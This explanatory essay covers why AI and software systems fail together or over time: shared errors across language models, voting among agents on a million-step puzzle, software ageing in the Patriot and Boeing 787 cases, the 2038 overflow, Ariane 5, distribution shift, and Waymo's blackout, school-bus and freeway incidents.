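AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI coding agents from five companies. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on 6 of the million inputs in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. They actually failed together on 426, 424 and 424. The similar totals suggest that much the same inputs were hard in every language.

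Large language models, the AI models behind chatbots and coding agents, also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

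Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. The models they tested are now old, but this pattern gives little reason to expect better ones to be more diverse. Shared errors also make it harder to use one model to check another. The models used as judges overrated less accurate ones, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct.

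*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 80% of the time but failed independently, their majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

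Some questions appear to be hard for every model, like the difficult inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

Agents built on the same model have even more in common. Pan and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which such agents often failed together, so multiplying their individual failure rates would badly underestimate the risk that they all fail at once. A team of agents may also fail to use the information it has. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Returning the agent to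 an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

### A million steps without an error

Voting among copies of one model can still work extremely well on some tasks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that made one mistake per 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes.

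The MAKER system gives each move to a new agent. The agent receives only the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, because a longer history can confuse a model. It returns the next move and the resulting positions. Several agents answer the same question, and the system keeps collecting answers until one is k votes ahead of every other.

If each agent is right with probability p and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the chance of choosing the wrong answer is

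1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

With p = 0.999 and a lead of two votes, the risk of an error is about one in a million per move, and the chance of completing the puzzle without an error is about 35%. With a lead of three, the risk falls to one in a billion per move, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, like the number of backup copies in Sandberg and Armstrong's calculation. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with a small, cheap model, and the system made every move correctly.

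Dividing the task into single moves is essential. If each agent had to plan a long series of moves, its answer would be right only if every move was right. As the series got longer, agents would agree less often, and the expected cost of reaching a decision would grow exponentially.

The calculation also assumes that agents make mistakes independently. In a trial on 10,000 moves, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice and found no move that it got wrong both times. In the full run, though, some moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model had become confused. When Meyerson and colleagues included these answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would be if mistakes were independent.

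Voting probably worked better on the puzzle than on the legal questions because the model made a different kind of mistake. It could follow the puzzle's rules but occasionally slipped, and it rarely made the same slip on another attempt. A model that misunderstands a law will usually misunderstand it again. If the most likely answer to a question is wrong, more votes only make the system more certain to choose it, and in a task that allows no errors, one step with a wrong answer ruins the result.

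This success was possible because the puzzle's steps were known in advance, a short description contained everything an agent needed, and the system could compare answers exactly. An agent's answer also changed nothing outside the system until the vote was over, so a bad answer only meant making another attempt. An agent that sends emails or edits a shared database would have to wait for the vote to finish before each action.

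Most importantly, Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents the strategy, because they wanted to test how well models follow instructions. That strategy works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the agents could have followed it perfectly for more than two million moves and still ended with every disk on the wrong peg.

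## Why does software fail with age when it cannot wear out?

Copies of a program share its design faults, and some of those faults do no harm until the program has run for days or been in use for years. The code does not decay, so on working hardware, a program given the same starting state and input will behave the same in thirty years as it does today.

Software still becomes less reliable with age, for three reasons. Errors build up in its memory while it runs, the world changes around it, and people damage its structure when they repair it. All three contributed to the failure of an American missile defence battery in 1991.

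### One tenth of a second

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A nearby Patriot battery was supposed to intercept such missiles but did not engage this one. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

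Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and examined only the range gate, a limited area around that point. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100… and never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains that the computer kept the first 23 binary digits after the point, which gave 0.1 × (1 − 2^(−20)), too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the converted time was wrong by 360,000/2^20, or 0.3433 seconds. GAO calculated how far this error moved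 the range gate from the missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The system lost its target after about 20 hours of running, when the gate had shifted by half its size. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

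Rounding alone should not have mattered, though. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are short by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. For pulses one second apart, the error would be a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres. Skeel found that the larger error came from an improvement that was only partly applied. Programmers adapting the twenty-year-old software to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate way to convert the time, but they inserted the new routine in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

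The battery was also operating under conditions its designers had not planned for. They had built the Patriot to shoot down aircraft flying over Europe at up to about Mach 2, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5. The shift in the range gate grows with the target's speed and the system's running time, so both changes increased it.

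On 11 February, the Army learned from Israeli data that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long, but they released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the system every few hours, which took only 60 to 90 seconds, would have kept the error small. Restarts might not have saved the barracks, because, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

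### Counters that run out

A clock that keeps perfect time can still fail when its counter reaches the largest number it can hold. A 32-bit counter can hold 2^32 different values. If half of them represent negative numbers, the largest is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. One more tick usually turns this into the most negative value.

In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power on every Boeing 787 at least once every 120 days. The FAA explained in its order (Federal Register, 2015) that a software counter in each generator control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into failsafe mode. If the four main units had started at the same time, they would all enter that mode together, even in flight, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power. Boeing had discovered the problem in laboratory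 tests.

The order does not give the counter's size, but Haworth (2015) noticed in *Stupid Software Errors* that 248 days is almost exactly how long a signed 32-bit counter can count hundredths of a second before it overflows. The same arithmetic explains other well-known limits.

| Counter | Ticks before overflow | Length of one tick | Time to overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds since start-up in Windows 95 | 2^32 | 0.001 seconds | 49.7 days |
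| Boeing 787 generator control unit (inferred) | 2^31 | 0.01 seconds | 248.6 days |
| Seconds since 1 January 1970, 32 bits | 2^31 | 1 second | 68 years |
| Seconds since 1 January 1970, 64 bits | 2^63 | 1 second | 292 billion years |

Past reliability does not help predict this kind of failure. After 248 good days, Laplace's rule would put the chance of failure on the next day at 1 in 250, when it was certain. Having four units did not help, because they all ran the same software and would fail at the same time unless they had been started on different days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) eventually required new software, at an estimated labour cost of $425 per aircraft, and allowed airlines to stop the regular shutdowns once they had installed it.

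The 68-year limit affects far more machines. Many systems store the date as a signed 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1970. On 19 January 2038 the count will overflow, and they will read the date as 13 December 1901. CISA's *Veeder-Root TLS4B Automatic Tank Gauge System* (2025), a warning from the US cybersecurity agency, describes a fuel tank gauge on which the overflow would disrupt functions including logins and leak detection. The manufacturer had no fix ready when the warning came out that October.

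SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* reports that attackers can trigger the bug before 2038 by using false GPS signals or false messages from a time server to move a device's clock forward. Pedro Umbelino, a researcher at the security company BitSight, found hundreds of thousands of devices on the internet that might be affected.

The remedy is to store the time in 64 bits. This is simple in principle, but it affects every program that exchanges times with another. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, made the change in version 13 for every processor family except one, which it keeps mainly to run old software. On its other 32-bit systems, users have to rebuild any software from outside Debian and check it for silent loss of data. A program that still uses the old format can go wrong because the software around it has improved,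 as with the Patriot.

### Planned restarts

The most common error that builds up in a running program is probably the *memory leak*, in which the program keeps taking memory from the operating system without returning all of it. Eventually the machine slows down or the program crashes. Engineers call this gradual decline *software ageing*.

*Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) proposed stopping a program in an orderly way before it fails and immediately restarting it in a clean state. A server can restart at its quietest time of day, and a long calculation can restart from a saved checkpoint. Huang and colleagues, who worked at AT&T, used the method in a system that collected telephone billing data. They also derived the conditions under which restarts are worth their cost.

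The main condition for planned restarts to reduce downtime is that the hazard rate rises while the program runs. Suppose a crash causes an hour of downtime and a planned restart takes two minutes. The table compares two imaginary programs that would each run for about 27 days on average before crashing if nobody restarted them. The hazard rate rises in proportion to running time in one program and stays constant in the other.

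| Planned restarts | Average daily downtime, rising hazard | Average daily downtime, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Every week | 0.7 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Every day | 2.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

Restarting the first program weekly cuts its downtime by two thirds, but restarting it daily loses most of that gain. Restarting the second program only adds downtime, because it is no more likely to crash after a month than after a minute. Dohi's *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* extends Huang's model to find the restart schedule with the lowest long-run cost. Restarts can also reveal hidden hardware faults, since many control systems test for them only when they start up or shut down, as Haworth points out.

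AI-written programs appear to age much as other programs do. Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, had AI tools write four web services, each in three programming languages. All 12 versions passed functional tests and then ran under load for 48 hours. Memory use rose steadily in 11 of them, by 1.3 to 4.4 megabytes an hour. Similar human-written services showed comparable trends. Santos and colleagues measured memory for the whole machine, so some of the growth may have come from the operating system.

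The software that runs AI models ages too. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, had the same language model answer requests for 36 hours in each of six setups. The server program's private memory grew in every setup, at rates from 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour. Because the model stayed the same, they concluded that the leak came from the software around it. At the highest rate, the leak would take almost nine months to fill one gigabyte, so users would have noticed practically nothing during the test.

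Cotroneo and Cukic found that a server that leaked 31 kilobytes an hour under heavy load leaked 103 under light load. They infer that the leak grows mainly with elapsed time, in which case testers could not find it faster by sending a month of requests in a day. They ran each setup only once, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Restarts clear a program's working memory, but not its files or databases. In the image-conversion service that Santos and colleagues tested in JavaScript, a failed conversion could leave temporary files on the disk, where they may well outlast the program. A restart can also erase information that the system needs. Tech Briefs describes work on systems with several copies of a server, where a copy that restarts may no longer match the others. Restarting also can't fix a fault triggered by the date, such as the one expected in 2038.

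### Neglect and repair

In 1994 the computer scientist David Parnas used the phrase "software aging" for a slower process, the decline of a product over years and many versions. He attributed this to owners either failing to change a program as needs change or changing it badly.

As an example of the former, Parnas mentioned a program from 1960 that would still do its job perfectly on the right computer. It had aged without anyone changing it, because people had come to expect instant responses and menus and would no longer want to use it.

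A program's designers usually follow some overall idea, and later programmers who don't know it make changes that break its rules. Parnas called this "ignorant surgery". Anyone who wants to understand the program must learn both the rules and the exceptions. Parnas adds that after many such changes, even the original designers no longer understand the program. Each repair then takes longer and is more likely to introduce new faults.

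Parnas's main remedy was to design for change by putting each decision that might change in a single part of the program. If the Patriot's software had converted the time in one place, for example, the programmers could have improved the conversion without leaving old versions behind.

Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of a large IBM operating system, tried to state such patterns as laws. The laws apply to programs that people use for real-world activities, where using the program changes what people want from it. The law of *continuing change* holds that people must keep adapting such a program or it will become less satisfactory. The law of *increasing complexity* holds that changes make the program more complex unless someone works to prevent this. Two related laws hold that its owners must keep adding functions to satisfy users, and that its quality will seem to decline unless the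 owners keep adapting it.

Lehman's other four laws concern the people and process behind the program. According to these laws, the process regulates itself, the rate of work stays roughly constant over the program's life, each release adds a similar amount, and feedback drives the whole process.

Researchers still disagreed about Lehman's laws after forty years. *The evolution of the laws of software evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez et al., 2013) reviewed the literature and found that most of the disputed results had appeared after Lehman last revised the laws. Open-source projects made better tests possible because they publish records of every change. *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles et al., 2013) used more than 15 years of such records to examine glibc, a basic library of the Linux system.

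Lehman expected growth to slow as complexity made each addition harder, and Linux is one of the best-known counterexamples. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu reported in 2000 that its core had been growing faster and faster for six years. Much of the new code was drivers for particular devices, which have little to do with one another. A program's growth can apparently continue for a long time without slowing if its new parts don't depend much on its old ones.

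The law of continuing change is the easiest to accept. The approach of 2038, for example, forces changes that owners cannot avoid. The law of increasing complexity is harder to test because it makes an exception for programs that somebody works to simplify. If a program becomes simpler, a defender of the law can say that somebody must have done that work. The law is more useful as advice to budget for simplification than as a prediction.

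### Models in a changing world

A trained AI model can also age without changing. Its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same, but they reflect the world as it was when its training data were collected. In 2022, Daniel Vela and colleagues tested four standard kinds of machine-learning model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. Performance declined with time since training in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. These were small models that made numerical predictions, so the 91% figure doesn't apply directly to today's language models.

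Retraining on newer data can restore accuracy, but like other repairs, it can disrupt whatever people have built on the old model. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found an early example when they compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. On a set of programming problems, the share of answers that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code. A person would have ignored the marks, but a program that ran the answers automatically would have failed.

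Besides its model, an AI agent depends on documents, databases and other companies' software, any of which can change without notice. Pan and colleagues describe a hypothetical maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong, although no single component has obviously failed. A change in the format that a tool expects can also make a capable agent fail. There is much less evidence about how often deployed agents fail this way than there is about memory leaks.

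The retesting that Pan and colleagues call for after every change must therefore cover an agent's tools and documents as well as its model. An operator can do this only if suppliers announce their changes. Keeping an old version of the model avoids surprises from the supplier, but the procedures, prices and laws it learned about will keep changing. The model will become outdated, like Parnas's program from 1960, and the operator will eventually have to risk an upgrade.

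## What happens when conditions differ from those a system was built for?

Even a new system can meet conditions its designers never allowed for. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course within 40 seconds of takeoff, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

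For steering, the rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure which way it is pointing and how it is moving. Both had the same hardware and software. Each ran a routine for aligning its sensors on the launch pad. The routine served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds. Engineers had arranged this for earlier Ariane rockets so that they could restart the countdown after a last-minute pause without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

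One of the routine's results depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and after about 37 seconds the number became too large and the backup unit shut down. Less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit did the same and sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

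Programmers had known that such conversions could fail, and they protected four of the seven variables they found at risk. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these variables either had physical limits or a large margin of safety. Nobody checked that reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The supplier tested the units in harsher physical environments than Ariane 5 required, but never with the signals they would receive during its flight. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

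Engineers originally planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped the idea in 1992. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted their technical reasons, but saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. Ariane 4's successful flights showed only that the equipment worked at the speeds Ariane 4 reached.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

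Ariane's programmers could have written down the limit of 32,767, but people can rarely find a machine-learning model's limits in its code, because they depend on its training data. Researchers distinguish three ways in which the data a model receives in use can differ from its training data.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same. When a self-driving car trained in the Arizona sun drives in San Francisco fog, stop signs look fainter but still mean stop. Ariane 5's higher speed was much the same kind of change.

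In *label shift*, some answers become more common, but the cases with a given answer look the same as before. Suppose a pattern of symptoms appears year-round in 80% of patients with flu and 8% of patients without it. In summer, when 1% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with the pattern has a 9% chance of having it. In winter, when 20% have flu, the chance is 71%. A model that learned from summer patients would miss most winter cases. Anyone who knows the winter rate can correct the model with the same arithmetic.

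In *concept shift*, the right answer to the same input changes. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The roads looked the same afterward, so a model trained before the switch to choose the correct side from a picture of the road would have been wrong every time, however much older Swedish data it had learned from.

### A limit on how much worse a model can get

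In 2010, the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound on how often a model can go wrong in a new setting. It applies to models that answer yes or no:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + D + λ.

D measures how different the two settings are. Two models of the type the designers are considering may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and D is the largest such gap in disagreement rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the two settings that any single model of this type can achieve.

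The proof compares the model with the best joint model. In the new setting, the model can be wrong only where the joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher than in the old setting. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their errors. The model's error in the new setting is therefore at most the sum of its error in the old setting, D, and the joint model's errors in both settings.

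If a model is wrong on 1% of cases in one city, D is 5% and λ is 2%, it will be wrong on at most 8% of cases in the next city, and it may do much better. Designers can estimate D from examples in the new city without knowing the right answers, because they only need to see where models disagree. To estimate λ they need the right answers as well, but often they just assume that it is small.

Concept shift breaks that assumption. In the Swedish case, D is zero because the pictures of the roads are the same before and after the switch. But any model that gets a picture right before the switch gets it wrong afterwards, so its errors in the two settings always add up to 100%. λ is therefore 100%, and the bound doesn't rule out any error rate after the switch.

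The bound also concerns average error, which can hide a rare but complete failure. Suppose a new city differs from the old one only in that one junction in 10,000 has a broken traffic light, and a model always fails at those junctions. D is then at most 0.01%, and the model's average performance will look excellent. The average is also the same whether the broken lights are spread evenly over the year or a power cut causes them all in one evening. Finally, the bound treats each case separately, but a car that stops at a junction changes the situation for the next car.

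### Seven thousand dark signals

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the company's figures, its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but they have failed in several unusual conditions. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights.

Waymo had prepared its cars for traffic signals that lose power. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car might also occasionally ask remote staff, who advise the car but don't drive it, to confirm its choice. On the day of the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and cars stood at junctions waiting for replies.

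Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages among the just over 800 cars that entered the blacked-out area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled cars, but this is probably the number of stoppages, since Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city. Even if every stoppage happened at a dark signal, the cars got through more than three quarters of the dark signals without a long wait, so a test of one car at one dark junction would probably have ended in a pass.

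Staff can easily handle requests for help from self-driving cars if the requests arrive independently. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time. On average, eight cars need help at once, and the number exceeds 20 less than 0.01% of the time, so a staff of 20 is almost always enough. But in a blackout, many requests arrive together, because hundreds of cars running the same software face the same confusing situation. If staff can answer 70 requests a minute and 100 arrive each minute, then after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait more than four minutes.

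KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Myrna Melgar, who chaired a city hearing on the blackout, said the company's support was adequate for day-to-day operations but not for disasters. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction matters for finding a remedy, although the software did control how often the cars requested remote help.

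Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that the requests had worked in smaller outages. It has since given the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing, a Waymo director said that the company could add remote staff as demand rose, but the company would not give numbers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, rejected the idea that blackouts are unusual. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

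### Fixes that cover part of the problem

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Waymo's cars had one rule for this and another for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Using the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

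NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal regulator, describes how this happened. The rule about blocking priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until a change elsewhere in the software gave it different inputs, much as a new rocket gave different inputs to Ariane's alignment routine. A system can therefore go through a distribution shift even when the roads haven't changed.

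Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 to fix illegal passing of school buses. It then filed a recall, which for software means a documented update. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Schools in Austin, Texas, had asked the company to stop driving while school buses were operating. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed the fixes were sufficient.

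On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, also records that five other vehicles passed the bus. A November update had stopped cars from putting the wrong rule first, but it could not correct a person's wrong answer.

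In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports the company's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. These statements can both be true, because the update came only about two months after the first known incident, so the later period was much longer, and the schools were watching more closely. To judge the fix, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. But the January case shows that the update didn't remove every way for a car to pass a stopped school bus.

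Construction zones on freeways caused a longer series of failures. Waymo had expected some difficulty. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes a Waymo executive as saying at the launch that on freeways "the edge cases are different". A Waymo engineer mentioned construction and police activity in particular. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the failures that spring, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* covers those in the autumn.

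| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | On six occasions in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed from 25 June |
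| 5 November | Three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 | Halted freeway rides in every city after California's ban, which also followed the incident below |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco | As above |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo pointed out that the US 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. The company had told CNN in June that such problems were largely isolated incidents, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. That defence would be stronger for human drivers, because we can infer little about one driver from another's mistake. Seven cars entering closed lanes on the same day suggests a shared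 weakness that will cause the same failure whenever the conditions return.

The June update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and gave those zones priority over other freeway hazards. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and patrol vehicles can also hold back traffic elsewhere. Each fix seems to have covered the situations that had already gone wrong and some similar ones. But people recognise construction zones by their purpose, and the signs of one can look very different, such as a sign on a ramp, a gap between cones or a line of slow trucks.

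The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two further recalls, filed on 19 November. One covered closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still developing a remedy. The other followed a collision in circumstances that would have been hard for testers to anticipate. The car had followed the directions of an officer controlling traffic at a junction, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

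### Wider data and better warnings

The most direct remedy is to build and test a system for a wider range of conditions. After the Ariane failure, the European Space Agency decided to feed simulated trajectories to the inertial units and to use real equipment in system tests wherever possible, as its *Ariane 501* (1996) explains. The simulations were practical because engineers could calculate how the rocket would fly.

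Nobody can work out in advance every situation a car will meet in a city, so the data have to come from driving. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company as saying it provides over half a million trips a week. At that rate, a situation that arises once in 100,000 trips will occur about five times a week. A test fleet making 5,000 trips a week would wait 20 weeks, on average, to see it once. A large fleet encounters rare conditions sooner, but with passengers on board. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo has continued to test on freeways since the ban, with trained specialists behind the wheel. This provides the same experience with less risk, but more slowly.

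So far there is little evidence that wider data has worked. Cars entered a construction closure again a little over four months after freeway service resumed. Three cars in November may be an improvement on seven in May, but nobody outside the company can tell without knowing how many closures the cars encountered.

A system can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs. Usually a program scores how much each input differs from the training data, or how uncertain the model is about its answer, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. This threshold is hard to set. Suppose one junction in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 99% of the dangerous junctions and 1% of the ordinary ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the dangerous junctions.

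In Waymo's incidents, though, the cars often detected the problem but the response failed. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. The car in Austin had also detected that it needed a second opinion, but the one it received was wrong. During the blackout, the cars requested more second opinions than anyone could supply. Detecting a problem is useful only if an effective response follows, and that response has to remain possible when many problems are detected at once.

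### Staying inside the envelope

If a system can't handle some condition, its operator can keep it away from that condition. Waymo did this on the day of the San Antonio flood. It changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The restriction applied to all 3,791 cars while Waymo worked on a permanent remedy.

One month later, on 20 May, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta and stranded Waymo cars. The company told AJC (2026), the city's main newspaper, that the flooding had begun before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood advisory, and that official alerts were only one of the inputs it used. The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, but got no answer. Waymo then halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts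 Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November, and that Waymo paused service there too.

Restricting the conditions in which a system operates is probably the most dependable of these remedies when the operator can tell where the limits are. A car that never uses freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone, whatever faults its software has. Restrictions also work for planned roadworks, because the authorities know about them beforehand and a company can put them on its maps. They work much less well for sudden floods, because they depend on a forecast that can fail in the same conditions that make the road dangerous.

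The remedy deprives riders of service. The November halt removed freeway service from all five of the Waymo operating areas that had it, out of 13 in total. A company that has just refused to suspend service near schools may not be the best judge of when that loss is justified. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* asks what criteria a company should use to stop operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. Koopman notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead of choosing between normal service and none.

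### When stopping is not safe

As a last resort, a machine can stop. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable state that a driverless car should then reach. Stopping works well when a railway signal turns red, because the railway is designed for trains to wait, but it works badly for machines that others depend on to keep moving.

In the extreme case of Ariane 5, the inertial units shut down because the specification required them to stop after any software error, on the assumption that the cause was a random hardware fault and the other unit would take over. This might have been a sensible precaution on the launch pad, but in flight it turned off two units whose hardware was working. The Inquiry Board thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's direction, and the European Space Agency decided that a fault should no longer shut down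 the processor.

On the night of the San Francisco blackout, stationary Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the substation fire that had caused the blackout, according to SFCTA. A city dispatcher who called the company's emergency line waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told a state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That is consistent with the city's count of at least three.

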